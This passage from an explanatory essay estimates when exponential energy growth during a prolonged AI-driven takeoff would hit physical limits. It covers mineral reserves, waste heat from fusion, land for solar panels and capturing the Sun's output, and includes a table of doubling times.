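Exponential growth can quickly use up even a huge stock of fuel. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to supply the world at its present rate of energy use for 25 billion years, but at 15% annual growth it would last less than 150 years. Using it that fast on Earth would be impossible, because the waste heat would boil the oceans decades before the deuterium ran out. A simulation by Nachtrieb and Smith, in which fusion keeps expanding until the deuterium runs out in 2200, doesn't include this heating.

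The 15% column also makes the limits look closer than they would be at AI's present growth, because it applies AI's growth rate to all the energy the world uses. Data centres use less than 0.3% of that energy. Growing at 15% a year, they would take almost 40 years to use as much energy as the whole world does now, so each date in that column would be about that much later.

Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that civilisation has to plan its expansion into space. Smith works for Blue Origin, which builds rockets, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that. It shows how soon growth at a given rate would reach each limit, but doesn't show that growth will continue at that rate.

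### When each limit would first be felt

These limits would barely affect a takeoff that lasts only months. Better software needs no extra energy, and AI could at first take electricity from other users. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity supply takes more than two years to double for the first time, even after AI and robots can do all the work.

In a takeoff that lasts many years, or in the industrial explosion that might follow a faster one, growth could reach several of the limits. The table shows when, counting from the start of rapid growth in energy supply. The last column assumes, following Davidson and Hadshar's work on robots, that the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, and so on, down to a minimum of two weeks.

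| Limit | Doublings | At one doubling a year | If doublings get faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reserves of caesium and iodine run out | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Known reserves of tin and nickel run out | 5 | 5 years | 4 years |
| Heat from fusion or fossil fuel matches today's greenhouse effect from human emissions | 6 | 6 years | 4.5 years |
| Binder's panels cover all land | 8.4 | 8 years | 5 years |
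| Heat from fusion or fossil fuel warms the Earth by 6 °C | 9 | 9 years | 5 years |
| Solar power on Earth reaches 3,000 times present use | 11.5 | 11.5 years | 5.5 years |
| Collectors capture the Sun's whole output | 41.5 | 41.5 years | 7 years |

Mineral shortages come first, but substitutes could postpone them. Waste heat is harder to avoid while industry stays on Earth, so it is the first firm physical limit on an economy that runs on fusion or fossil fuel. The first firm limit on an economy that runs on sunlight is probably the area available for panels.

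The last row is much less certain than the others, because it assumes that builders could work as fast in space as on Earth. With Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year delay, capturing the Sun's output would take decades. The speed of light would limit growth in resources only after that, since even a signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest other star.
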